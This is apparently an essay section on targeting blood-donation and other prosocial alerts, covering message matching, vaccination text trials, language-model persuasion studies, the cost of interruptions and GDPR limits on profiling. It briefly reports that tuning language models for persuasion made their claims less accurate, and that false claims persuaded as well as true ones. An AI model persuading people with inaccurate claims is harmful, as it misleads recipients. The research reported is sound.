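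For two messages whose outcomes follow a normal distribution, Shchetkina and Berman derive the gain from perfect matching over the better single message:

gain = v × φ(d/v) − d × [1 − Φ(d/v)], where v = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

The gain depends on three quantities. The within-treatment variation, σ, is how much people's outcomes differ when they all get the same message. The cross-treatment correlation, ρ, is how closely people's outcomes under one message track their outcomes under the other. The gap between the two messages' average outcomes is d. The quantity v combines σ and ρ to measure how much the difference between the messages varies from person to person. The symbols φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

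Suppose donors' chance of giving blood averages 10% after a message about the shortage and 11% after a thank-you. The first row below shows the gain from matching the message to each donor, compared with sending everyone the thank-you. Each later row changes one of the three factors. All figures except ρ are in percentage points.

| | σ | ρ | d | Gain from matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.32 |
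| Donors differ half as much | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Responses to the two messages are less alike | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.15 |
| The thank-you is much better on average | 4 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.03 |

In blood donation, the main obstacle to matching messages is probably that a donor's responses to different messages are correlated. A keen donor may respond to either message and a lapsed donor to neither, so it would hardly matter which message each one gets, even though donors differ a great deal. Facebook's experiment with hospitals may have had the same problem, since its model relied mainly on facts about the donor.

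A sender can lower the correlation by writing messages that give people different reasons to act. Ten rewordings of the same shortage appeal leave little scope for matching. But the more the messages differ, the more likely one of them is to work better on everyone. Shchetkina and Berman show that adding messages can even shrink the gain from matching, because a larger set is more likely to contain one outstanding message. The blood service still benefits, because it can send that message to everyone.

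### Two flu-vaccination trials

Shchetkina and Berman applied these ideas to two large trials of texts that encouraged flu vaccination. In *A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered through Text Messages* (2022), Patel, Milkman and colleagues texted patients of two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger, in the three days before a doctor's appointment. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022), Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues texted Walmart pharmacy customers. Both teams chose at random who got which text and who got none. On average, the texts raised vaccination by about 2 percentage points in each trial.

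Shchetkina and Berman trained five matching methods on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. As with the financial-aid reminders, they judged each method by the results of patients who had, by chance, received the option it would have picked. A causal forest adapted to choose among many messages did best in both trials.

| | Penn Medicine and Geisinger | Walmart |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 74,811 | 689,693 |
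| Texts tested | 19 | 22 |
| Characteristics used for matching | 22 | 12 |
| Vaccinated, best single text | 31.5% | 31.2% |
| Vaccinated, texts matched by the causal forest | 37.3% | 32.4% |
| Relative gain | 18% | 4% |
| Relative gain from the other four methods | 3% to 11% | 0% to 3% |

The estimated gain of 5.8 percentage points at Penn and Geisinger is large, about three times what an average text achieved over no text, but it is imprecise. Only about one patient in 20 happened to get the option that the forest would have chosen, so the 37.3% figure is based on roughly 1,100 people. If we treat the two vaccination rates as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 10 points. The Walmart gain of 1.2 points has an interval from about −0.3 to 2.7, so it may be zero. The 18% figure is the highest of five results, so it is more likely to be partly luck.

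Shchetkina and Berman attribute the difference between the trials mainly to the patient records. Penn and Geisinger's records included patients' previous flu vaccinations, smoking status and weight, all of which were missing from Walmart's data. Under the same text, predicted chances of vaccination had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points at Penn and Geisinger but only 8 at Walmart. When the researchers used only the characteristics that both datasets contained, the Penn and Geisinger figure fell to 9. The correlation between texts favoured Walmart (0.61 against 0.80), but not by enough to make up for its less detailed records.

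The explanation is plausible, but the estimates behind it probably exaggerate how differently patients respond to different texts. A σ of 27 points and a ρ of 0.80 imply that the difference between any two texts varies across patients with a standard deviation of about 17 points, which is hard to believe when the texts raised vaccination by 2 points on average. The likely cause is noise, because the researchers trained the models behind these estimates on only about 2,600 patients per text. Two noisy models will give different predictions for a patient even if both texts would work equally well on that patient. This makes the correlation look lower than it is, and the scope for matching look larger.

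A social platform shouldn't have the records that seemed to help. At Penn and Geisinger, the characteristics the forest model used most included whether a patient was Black and whether they had high blood pressure. A platform would have to infer such traits, and people who sign up for blood alerts haven't agreed to that.

Some of the gain may not come from the wording either, because the forest could also assign no text, which is a decision about whom to prompt. It tended to do this for older patients. It did match a message to the person when it assigned a joke about the flu to the youngest patients who hadn't had a flu vaccine before.

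A direct test should settle much of this. In 2024 Geisinger registered *A Prospective Randomized Trial of Personalized Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccinations* (Brietzke and colleagues, 2024), with about 90,000 patients. The plan was to split 75,000 of them into three equal groups. The first would get a text that an algorithm had matched to each patient, the second would get the best single text from the earlier trial, which says that a flu vaccine is "reserved" for the patient, and the third would get a simple reminder. The other 15,000 patients would get no special message.

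The trial can detect a difference of 1.1 points between matched texts and the best single text, so it would easily detect a gain near 5.8 points. It uses only 12 of the 19 original texts, which may reduce the gain somewhat. Geisinger planned to finish enrolling patients in December 2024, but no results seem to be public yet.

### What one past action reveals

A sender may need fewer than 22 characteristics to match a message to a person. Brody, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Behavioral Interventions Based on Past Behavior*, used only whether a person had got a flu shot the year before. They reasoned that people who had got one probably want another and need help to follow through, whereas the others may first need a reason to want one.

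An online experiment with 2,602 people tested a two-minute video about the flu vaccine. Among those who had skipped the vaccine the year before, the video raised the share who planned to get vaccinated by nearly 13 percentage points. It made almost no difference to the others' plans. The researchers then ran two field experiments that measured actual vaccinations.

The first field experiment involved 14,760 patients with an upcoming doctor's appointment. The team's poster, *Targeting Behavioral Interventions Based on Baseline Motivation Increases Vaccine Uptake* (2022), describes three groups. One got no flu messages. The other two got texts encouraging them to have a flu shot at the appointment, with a link to a video about either the flu or exercise. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Nudges*, the second covered nearly three million customers of a pharmacy chain,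 which insisted on a short informative text instead of the video.

| Effect on vaccination (percentage points) | Had a flu shot the year before | Had no flu shot the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics: reminder | +3.8 | No significant effect |
| Clinics: flu video, on top of the reminder | No significant effect | +3.8 |
| Pharmacy: reminder | About +1 | No significant effect |
| Pharmacy: short informative text | No effect | No effect |

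The reminder's results are fairly convincing because the same pattern appeared in both settings. The smaller effect at the pharmacy makes sense, since clinic patients already had an appointment and got the text in their doctor's name, while pharmacy customers still had to arrange a visit. UCLA Anderson Review reports that every $100 spent on reminding people who had been vaccinated the year before led to about 55 extra vaccinations, or less than $2 each.

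The evidence for the video is weaker. Its effect didn't differ significantly between the two groups of clinic patients, so the data don't firmly show that it works better on people who skipped the vaccine. UCLA Anderson Review describes the 3.8 points as the effect on people who watched, and only about 42% of those who received the flu link clicked it. If the video did nothing for the rest, its average effect on everyone who got the link would be about 1.6 points. These patients also seem to come from the Penn and Geisinger trial, since they attended the same health systems in the same months. We therefore can't count the two analyses as independent.

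At the clinic, reminders helped one group and information helped the other, but the flu video came with a reminder. Sending both to every patient would therefore have helped both groups, and matching would only have spared some people a link they could easily ignore. At the pharmacy, the informative text didn't beat the reminder in either group, so the results lack the crossover that Shchetkina and Berman require. The pharmacy could use past vaccination to decide whom it was worth reminding, but this gave it no reason to send anyone the informative text.

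For that purpose, one yes-or-no fact was enough, where a platform might otherwise have built a detailed profile. A blood service could use the date of each donor's last donation in the same way. No one seems to have tested such a simple rule directly against a detailed profile, so a profile might still improve results. But a service can explain a one-fact rule in a sentence, and a donor can check whether the fact is right.

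People who have never given blood are harder to reach this way. The flu studies suggest that reminders have little effect on them, and that a short text explaining why donation matters may not have much either. A longer conversation might work better, which is one reason people are interested in language models.

### Appeals written by language models

Language models make it easy to write a different appeal for every person, but researchers were working toward this even before the current models. *Persuasion for Good*, a 2019 project, collected online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children, as a step toward automated persuaders that would adapt to each listener. Researchers still use this kind of task. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), a model talks to a partner who has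 earned $2 and picks a strategy for each reply, such as giving a factual reason or appealing to concern for children.

The best-known evidence for personalised AI messages is *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). In four studies with 1,788 people, messages that ChatGPT had matched to a person's personality, politics or moral values were more influential than unmatched ones. ChatGPT needed only a short prompt naming the trait. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) describes the outcomes as ratings of persuasiveness and measures such as willingness to pay or donate, which are not the same as actual donations.

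Larger experiments on political opinions found much smaller effects from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included facts such as age, gender and party. Personal data increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than 1 point.

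Instructing the model to give people facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, over five times the 0.43 points added by personal data. However, a model can adapt to what a person says in conversation even if it starts with no information about them. The 0.43 points therefore measures only what stored data adds beyond that, and tailoring as a whole could have a larger effect.

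*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that used both one-off messages and interactive chats. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports that opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and that neither personalised messages nor chats moved them further than a single generic message.

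We should be careful about applying these results to blood donation, because changing someone's opinion differs from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with a model raised the rate of signing real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Similarly, according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), varying a chatbot's emotional language and personality in recent experiments on charity conversations changed people's trust in it and the empathy they felt, but did not consistently change what they gave.

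### Experiments with real donations

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* is the most direct test of personalised appeals for money. Each participant saw six short posts for six cancer charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with the opposite traits. People wrote half of the posts, and a language model wrote the other half.

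In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts did not raise significantly larger donations than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The language model's posts were the same in both experiments. The human posts were new, and the researchers had asked the writers of the personalised ones to write for someone like themselves. The larger gain in the second experiment may have come from those human writers, although the data can't show this reliably. Participants in that experiment rated the model's personalised and generic posts almost equally persuasive, averaging 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

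The design also favours personalisation in a way that a real appeal wouldn't, because all six posts are on one page and a well-matched post can attract money that would otherwise have gone to another charity. The experiment shows that matching can change how people divide a small sum, but not that it makes them give more in total.

Matching can also go wrong. In the first experiment, posts written for the opposite kind of person raised less than correctly matched ones. In the second, they raised about the same as generic posts, but people found the model's mismatched posts less convincing than its generic ones. A platform that guesses someone's religion or politics will sometimes be wrong, and each wrong guess reduces whatever it gains from the right ones. It will rarely get every trait backwards, so the typical loss should be smaller than in this experiment.

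In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,950 Americans to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A conversation with a language model raised the malaria charity's share by 46.6%, and a fixed message from a model raised it by 28.7%. This experiment too moved money between charities rather than increasing the total. The researchers called the conversations personalised, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal data, because a conversation is also longer and lets people raise objections. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, apparently a later report of the same experiment, calls the conversation simply a dialogue.

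The largest effect on donations came from an experiment that used one strategy for everyone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children. Each of 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The model was told to explain, with concrete facts, what a donation achieves. It raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, while the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

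No group in this experiment got a message based on stored personal data, so we can't tell whether such data would have added anything. But the result shows how much a sender can gain from a better appeal without building profiles. When the researchers gave the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, though, they could no longer detect an effect. A ten-minute conversation in a paid study is also very different from a blood alert on a busy person's phone.

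### What this means for a blood alert

A platform that wants more donations should therefore improve the message before personalising it. A good alert might say which hospital needs blood, how many patients a donation can help and when the clinic is open. Some of the most effective flu texts told people a vaccine was waiting for them. A blood service could tell a donor that it is holding an appointment for them, if this is true.

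Messages written by language models call for particular caution because they may be inaccurate. In the 2025 study of political opinions, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and that people could hardly tell them apart. Staff at a blood service can check one alert before it goes to 100,000 donors, but they can't check a different alert for each donor. It would be safer for a model to draft a few messages, for staff to approve them, and for any matching rule to choose only among the approved ones.

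Telling people that a model helped to write an appeal may also reduce its effect. In *AI helps until you say it does* (Niu, Wang and colleagues), fundraising letters by people and by a model increased donations by similar amounts, but the increase disappeared when the researchers disclosed AI's involvement. Disclosure may weaken a short factual alert less than a letter that tries to move the reader, but this needs testing.

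A trial of matching should include the best single message as a comparison, and it will need to be large to detect a difference. In the starting case of the example above, perfect matching raised the donation rate by 0.32 percentage points. A trial would need about 150,000 donors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. A local blood service couldn't run a trial that large and would do better to focus on writing one good message.

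## What prompts cost the people who receive them

An alert with a better message still interrupts the person who receives it. The earlier example of 100,000 donors used invented figures for the harm each interruption does, and supporters of targeting tend to assume this harm is close to zero. Economists have tried to measure it, mostly in fundraising, and their estimates range from a few cents to a few dollars per request.

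### Two experiments with a Danish charity

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from two email experiments with past donors to DanChurchAid, a large Danish charity, reported in *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016). In the first, in 2013, everyone got an email asking for a donation within ten days. A randomly chosen half also got a reminder a week later, unless they had already given or unsubscribed.

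| | One email | Email and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8,692 | 8,699 |
| Gave | 30 (0.35%) | 46 (0.53%) |
| Unsubscribed | 186 (2.14%) | 318 (3.67%) |

The reminder brought in 16 more donors but led 132 more subscribers to unsubscribe, about eight for each extra donor. The rise in donors just misses conventional significance (p = 0.07), but the rise in unsubscriptions is far too large to be chance. Gravert's *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, in Behavioral Scientist, puts the two increases at 66% and 76%, while the counts in the table give 53% and 71%. Some of the 132 would probably have left at the next newsletter anyway, since the reminder gave them a second unsubscribe link.

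The second experiment, in 2015, involved about 43,500 people and varied one sentence. Everyone read that the charity usually sent one email a month. A third also read that they would get only one email in the next three months, and another third that a donor would add a meal for a poor child to each gift made in response to the next email. The unsubscription rate was 0.49% in the control group, who read neither addition, 0.30% among people who expected fewer emails and 0.36% among those who expected the matching gift, though this last difference was only marginally significant. Donations were about the same in all three groups. People therefore seem to unsubscribe partly because of the emails they expect to get in the future.

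Announcing fewer emails may only have delayed some people's decision to unsubscribe. When the next email arrived four weeks later, 0.62% of the people who had expected fewer emails unsubscribed, compared with 0.48% of the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but the total number of people who unsubscribed over the two emails was almost equal between the groups, at 134 and 141. When the charity asked people why they were leaving, some gave answers like "I give when I can, but not when you ask".

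### Putting a price on annoyance

Nobody can observe how annoyed a subscriber is, so Damgaard and Gravert infer it from who stays on the list. In their model, every email costs each recipient the same amount of annoyance, which includes guilt and lost time. It also reminds people to give, which some of them enjoy. A person unsubscribes when the annoyance she expects from future emails outweighs the pleasure she would miss by forgetting to give. The model values a donation of g kroner to the donor at:

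a × ln(1 + g) − g

Here a is how generous the person feels that month, and subtracting g accounts for the money she gives up. Damgaard and Gravert used four and a half years of donation records to estimate how a varies. They then found the annoyance cost at which the model predicts the observed unsubscription rate of about 0.5%. If people plan a year ahead, that cost is 12.95 kroner ($2.35) per email.

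This figure depends heavily on the formula. A typical gift in the second experiment was about 200 kroner ($36). In the model, someone who chooses to give that amount must have an a of 201, so her pleasure minus the gift is worth 201 × ln(201) − 200, or about 866 kroner ($157). That seems too much pleasure to get from a $36 donation. If people enjoy giving less than this, they lose less by leaving the list, and a smaller annoyance cost would explain the same number of people leaving. However, the model assumes that unsubscribing takes no effort. If many people dislike the emails but never get round to unsubscribing, the estimate is too low.

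Other results changed before Damgaard and Gravert (2018) published the final article. *A decade of nudging* (Damgaard, 2020) reports the later figures. The table gives both sets in kroner per person contacted, except for the annoyance cost, which is per email. Future donations are discounted at 2% to 10% a year.

| | 2016 working paper | 2018 article |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance cost | 12.95 | 12.95 |
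| Average effect on potential donors | −1.69 | +1.50 |
| Money raised at once | 1.38 | 3.07 |
| Later donations lost | 0.38 to 1.13 | 1.75 to 5.27 |
| Net effect on the charity | +0.25 to +1.00 | −2.19 to +1.33 |

According to the working paper's summary, a reminder makes potential donors worse off on average and earns the charity a net $0.18 per person (the 1 krone in the table). In the published article, potential donors gain slightly on average, and the charity may gain or lose. The $2.35 is therefore the loss to someone who gets a reminder and doesn't give, while the average effect on everyone is much smaller and may be positive. A positive average also fits the model better, because people in the model leave if they expect to lose from future emails, and more than 99% stayed. Annoyance still matters a great deal in the published article, where ignoring it would raise the average benefit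 from 1.50 kroner to 14.45.

The charity's losses are very uncertain. In the working paper, they are based on an estimate that people who unsubscribed gave 0.62 kroner a month less as a result, with a standard error of about 2 kroner.

Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by asking people what a message is worth to them. Behavioral Scientist describes a study in which households said how much they would pay for another year of home energy reports. The researchers concluded that the reports benefited society by about $0.70 per household a year, but Damgaard notes that some households wanted to be paid to receive them. A platform could similarly offer donors a small payment to go without alerts for a month and see who accepts.

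### People who go out of their way not to be asked

Doorstep appeals show that many people would rather not be asked, including some who give when they are. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) approached 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of a local children's hospital or a little-known charity from another state. Some households got a flyer the day before announcing the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box people could tick to decline the visit. If people give mainly because they enjoy it, a flyer should make them more likely to answer the door.

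The plain flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23%. The plain flyer did not reduce giving. The box reduced the share of households giving to the hospital by 28% and to the other charity by 40%, and almost all of the lost gifts were $10 or less. Only one household gave by post or online.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that saying no cost people about $3.80 when the visitor was collecting for the hospital and $1.40 when it was for the other charity. They also estimate that half of the donors would have preferred not to be asked. More people were willing to give to the hospital, yet refusing it was more unpleasant. Blood donation is also a popular cause, so an appeal for blood may be particularly uncomfortable to refuse.

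Even a brief request can put people off. For *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) placed Salvation Army bell-ringers outside a supermarket near Boston. When the bell-ringers kept quiet, hardly anyone avoided them. When they tried to make eye contact and said "Please give today", giving rose by 45% to 69%. But of the shoppers who were heading for a door with a bell-ringer and could easily use another, nearly a third did so. The detour to a side door was about 70 feet and took 16 seconds, which is worth about 8 cents at local wages. Andreoni and colleagues estimate that saying no cost people who didn't avoid the bell-ringer an average of 4 cents. The cost could be much higher for those who did, since some of them might have walked a lot further if they had to.

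The experiment lasted only four days, and the researchers had overlooked the side door when planning it. But in *Fair weather avoidance* (Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues, 2015), a similar experiment in Alaska, 8.9% of shoppers avoided a solicitor in normal weather. On a day when it was −18 °C, nobody seemed to avoid the solicitor, who was there for only an hour. If a cold walk is enough to stop people from avoiding a request, most of them can't mind it much.

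Andreoni and colleagues argue that people who avoid requests are not necessarily selfish. Someone who expects to feel empathy or guilt when passing a charity bell-ringer has a reason to use another door, while a purely selfish person can walk past without feeling anything.

When people get a notification, no one is standing in front of them waiting for an answer. In a post for Oxford University Press (2012), DellaVigna and his co-authors say their results probably explain less about low-pressure appeals such as letters. A plain blood alert is probably most like the silent bell-ringer, but a message that names Farah's friends, or says everyone is counting on her, is closer to the spoken request.

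### When prompts add up

These estimates mostly concern one request at a time, and studies of apps suggest that people tire of repeated ones. *Investigating the Role of Situational Disruptors in Engagement with Digital Mental Health* (2025) describes an eight-week programme of daily text messages, in which average daily responsiveness fell from 93% in the first week to 47% in the last. One participant said it had become "like a chore". *Make yourself comfortable* (2025) tested smartwatch prompts about heat and noise. At least half of the participants felt some annoyance, which grew as the study went on. The messages in both studies were meant to help their recipients, so people might have less patience with prompts that mainly help others.

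Damgaard reports a similar decline at the Smithsonian Institution, which sent members up to eight rounds of reminders to renew. The response rate was 23.2% in the first round and much lower in later ones. Members' extra gifts the next year were also about $0.70 smaller for each additional round they had needed. The analysis compared the same members across different years, so the drop doesn't just reflect differences between keen and reluctant members.

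Sending fewer notifications can have benefits, but they may take a long time to appear. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Facebook sent some users only a few notifications for a year. At first they used Facebook less, but by the end of the year they were using it more than people who got the usual number. A test that lasted a few weeks would have found only the drop. Similarly, a blood service that tried sending fewer alerts for a month might notice the lost donations but miss that it had kept donors who would otherwise have left.

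Choosing recipients and times more carefully can also reduce annoyance. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025) reports on a financial app that let an AI agent decide whom to message and when. Over eight weeks, people unsubscribed 21% less often than under fixed rules, though the app sent messages just as frequently. This supports the case for targeting, at least for the average user.

### When a prompt is worth sending

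Now that we have a price for the interruption, we can express the earlier cut-off in dollars. If an interruption costs $2.35 and the uplift is half a percentage point, the platform has to interrupt 200 people to get one extra act, at a total cost of $470. The act therefore has to be worth more than $470 after subtracting the burden on the person who does it. The table gives the break-even value for other interruption costs, and for an uplift of 1.4 percentage points, the average in the nudge-unit trials.

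| Cost of each prompt | Uplift of 0.5 points | Uplift of 1.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| $0.04 (bell-ringer) | $8 | $3 |
| $1.40 (little-known charity at the door) | $280 | $100 |
| $2.35 (charity email) | $470 | $168 |
| $3.80 (children's hospital at the door) | $760 | $271 |

A blood donation in a severe shortage could easily be worth more than any of these amounts, because a patient may die without it. A routine donation to a well-stocked blood bank might not be worth $470. A $20 gift to charity would have to do about $490 worth of good to break even, or less if the donor enjoyed giving it.

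The calculation should also count people who switch off their alerts. Suppose a donation is worth $100, an alert raises the chance of donating by half a percentage point, and an interruption costs 5 cents. Each alert then has a net benefit of 45 cents. If a donor who would have received 120 more alerts over ten years switches them off, the lost benefit is 120 × $0.45 = $54. If one extra alert leads 1% of recipients to do so, the average loss is 54 cents per recipient, which is more than the alert's 45-cent benefit. In the first Danish experiment, the reminder raised unsubscriptions by 1.5 percentage points.

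The email estimate may be too high for an app alert that someone has requested. DanChurchAid's donors had agreed to let it keep their email addresses when they gave, but that shows less interest than asking to hear about blood shortages. Farah may be glad to know about a shortage even in a week when she can't help.

A phone alert can interrupt people at dinner, whereas they see an email only when they open their inbox. People may also put up with unwanted alerts if the setting is hard to find, or if switching alerts off would silence messages from friends. A low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence that alerts are harmless. A requested alert probably costs most people much less than $2.35, but there seems to be no published estimate.

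### Who gets asked again and again

The average burden of prompts doesn't show how that burden is distributed. A platform that targets people by how they respond will tend to prompt those who have already helped. In Facebook's blood donation model, the most important input was whether a donor had recently taken action.

Grunewald, Oslislo and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Charitable Giving*, show why this is tempting. They matched 7.6 million payments by regular donors in Germany to the 52 letters a charity sent over six years. Some letters asked for a one-off gift, and others asked people to increase their monthly donation. A one-off appeal sent 30 to 120 days before a request for an increase made that request 32% less effective. However, compared with people who hadn't received the one-off appeal, those who had given in response to it raised their monthly donations by nearly four times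 as much, while those who had received it but not given raised theirs by less than half as much.

Grunewald and colleagues suggest that charities use recent gifts to find people who may agree to give more. This makes sense for the charity, but it means that people who give are then asked to give again.

That may be fine if the donor likes to help. A few shoppers in the supermarket experiment seem to have gone out of their way to reach the bell-ringer. But donation records don't show whether people gave out of generosity or guilt. If half the people who gave at the door would rather not have been asked, a model trained on their donations would still rate them all as good people to ask again. Women and older people may also bear more of the burden. They were more likely to give in the second Danish experiment, so a model that ranked people by response probability would probably send them more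 appeals.

Treating everyone alike isn't clearly fairer, since Erik would then get as many alerts as Dina. Responsive donors have a stronger complaint if the platform asks too much of them or makes it hard to stop the requests. Limiting what it asks of each person would address this without sending pointless alerts to everyone else.

### Caps, rotation and pauses

Suppose a platform has 1,000 donors and 2,400 alerts to send in a year. Each alert has an uplift of 5 percentage points for 200 responsive donors and 0.5 points for the other 800. The last column shows what happens if responsive donors tire of alerts, so their uplift falls to 1 point after the fourth alert in a year.

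| Rule | Alerts per responsive donor | Alerts per other donor | Extra donations, no fatigue | Extra donations, with fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest uplift first, no cap | 12 | 0 | 120 | 56 |
| Highest uplift first, cap of 4 | 4 | 2 | 48 | 48 |
| Rotation through all donors | 2.4 | 2.4 | 34 | 34 |

Without fatigue, the cap reduces donations by 72, which is a lot to give up to share the burden. With fatigue, it reduces them by only 8 and spares each responsive donor eight alerts. To estimate how many donations a cap would lose, a platform therefore needs to know how uplift changes with repeated alerts, not just the uplift of a single alert.

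A cap also protects people whom the model has misjudged and is easy to explain, but it has to be low enough to matter. Facebook's limit of one notification every 14 days would allow 26 a year, although someone who must wait eight weeks between donations can give blood only about six times a year.

Rotating prompts among donors shares the interruptions equally, but most go to people who rarely respond. Rotation works better among donors with similar estimated uplifts. If Farah's estimate is 2.1 points and her neighbour's is 2.0, the difference is probably noise, but a strict ranking would put Farah first every time. Alternating between them would lose very few responses.

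Pauses are useful whether or not the person helped. Blood donors already have to wait after giving, and a longer break may do little harm. In the German data, people who had given were still more responsive up to 120 days later, while the negative effect of an unanswered appeal had mostly faded after about 90 days. Three months is therefore a reasonable first guess for either pause, though monthly donors to a charity may differ from blood donors. The language app Duolingo stops its usual reminders after five days without practice and tells the user that the reminders don't seem to be working. A blood service could do the same after several unanswered alerts.

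The platform can't learn from any of these rules whether a donor minds being asked, but an "ask me less often" button on each alert would help. *It's me again… Ask Avoidance and the Dynamics of Charitable Giving* (Späth, 2021) reports a laboratory test of a similar option with 178 people. Each had €10 and could give some of it to the Red Cross. Those who faced three requests gave €1.44 on average, while those who could decline further requests after the first gave €1.96. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that the option reduced donations. About 30% of the people who had the option used it.

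Späth describes those who don't use the option as "lucrative targets" for fundraisers. They are probably also the people who mind requests least, but the platform should still cap how often it asks them. It should also check how many alerts it sends to the donors it prompts most. All three rules in the table send an average of 2.4 alerts per donor, but one of them sends 12 to the same 200 people.

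## What data protection and platform law allows

European data protection law is strict about which data a sender uses to choose recipients and about letting people refuse, but it doesn't cap how many alerts a willing donor may get. A good cause seldom exempts a sender from these rules, though it can help to justify a prediction. Since February 2026, British charities have also had more freedom to email their supporters.

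### Legal grounds for a prediction

The EU's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept a similar version after leaving the EU. Predicting who will respond to a blood alert is profiling under the GDPR, so the sender needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The list does not include doing good, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has confirmed that it is exhaustive, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 1 August 2022, C-184/20*.

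Consent is the most obvious legal basis for a prosocial prompt. It has to be specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A national blood service may instead have a public task set by law, but a private platform rarely does. Article 6 of the GDPR also allows processing to protect the vital interests of another person, who could in principle be a patient, but the GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, reserve this basis for cases where no other fits. A platform that can ask donors for permission months in advance will struggle to meet that condition.

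The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests, where a good cause matters most. The sender must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the recipient's interests and rights must not outweigh that aim. Article 6 includes the interests of third parties, so patients' need for blood weighs in the sender's favour.

The CJEU has been strict about whether using personal data is necessary, though. In 2024 it pointed out that a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' details to sponsors could have asked the members first. A platform that wants to search a million users' data for likely donors could also ask first. In 2023 the court held that people who use a free social network can't reasonably expect it to personalise advertising with their data unless they consent. Blood alerts are not commercial advertising, so a court might be more lenient. Even so, a platform that selected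 donors from years of clicks would have a weak legal case without consent.

### Health data and inferences

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of especially sensitive data, including data about health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions, unless an exception applies. Social platforms rarely hold medical records, so the ban's effect on them depends largely on whether it covers inferences from other data.

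The CJEU decided in 2022 that personal data can count as sensitive because of what people can infer from it. Lithuania required certain officials to declare their private interests online, and one official objected because the declaration named his partner. Readers could deduce his sexual orientation from the name, so the court held that publishing it involved sensitive data. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the ruling covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

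In 2023 the court went further and held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it also held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though customers may be buying for someone else. So Article 9 probably protects a woman even if a model wrongly flags her as pregnant, which is consistent with Mühlhoff's account of predictive privacy.

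The CJEU's *AR v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2026) concerned Austria's online publication of athletes' doping bans. The court ruled that doping data is not necessarily health data, according to MLex's *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026). ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) adds that the classification depends on context, and that health data can concern past, present or future health.

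A blood service's record of the date Farah last donated reveals little except that she was well enough to give. A platform pausing her alerts for nine months may suggest that she is pregnant. A low response score is harder to classify, because nobody could deduce an illness from the score alone. People who are ill may get one, but so will people who have changed jobs or lost interest.

Donation records can be sensitive. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data* that publishing a gift to a particular cause could reveal the donor's political or religious beliefs. The same reasoning could apply to a platform that uses past gifts to predict who will give again.

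The main exception to Article 9 is explicit consent, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) explains. The exception for vital interests applies only when the person can't consent, so it might cover someone who is unconscious but not a healthy donor. The public health exception needs a basis in EU or national law, which a platform can't create.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data but let developers train AI models on some sensitive data, with safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position, so the existing rules still apply in December 2026.

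### The right to object

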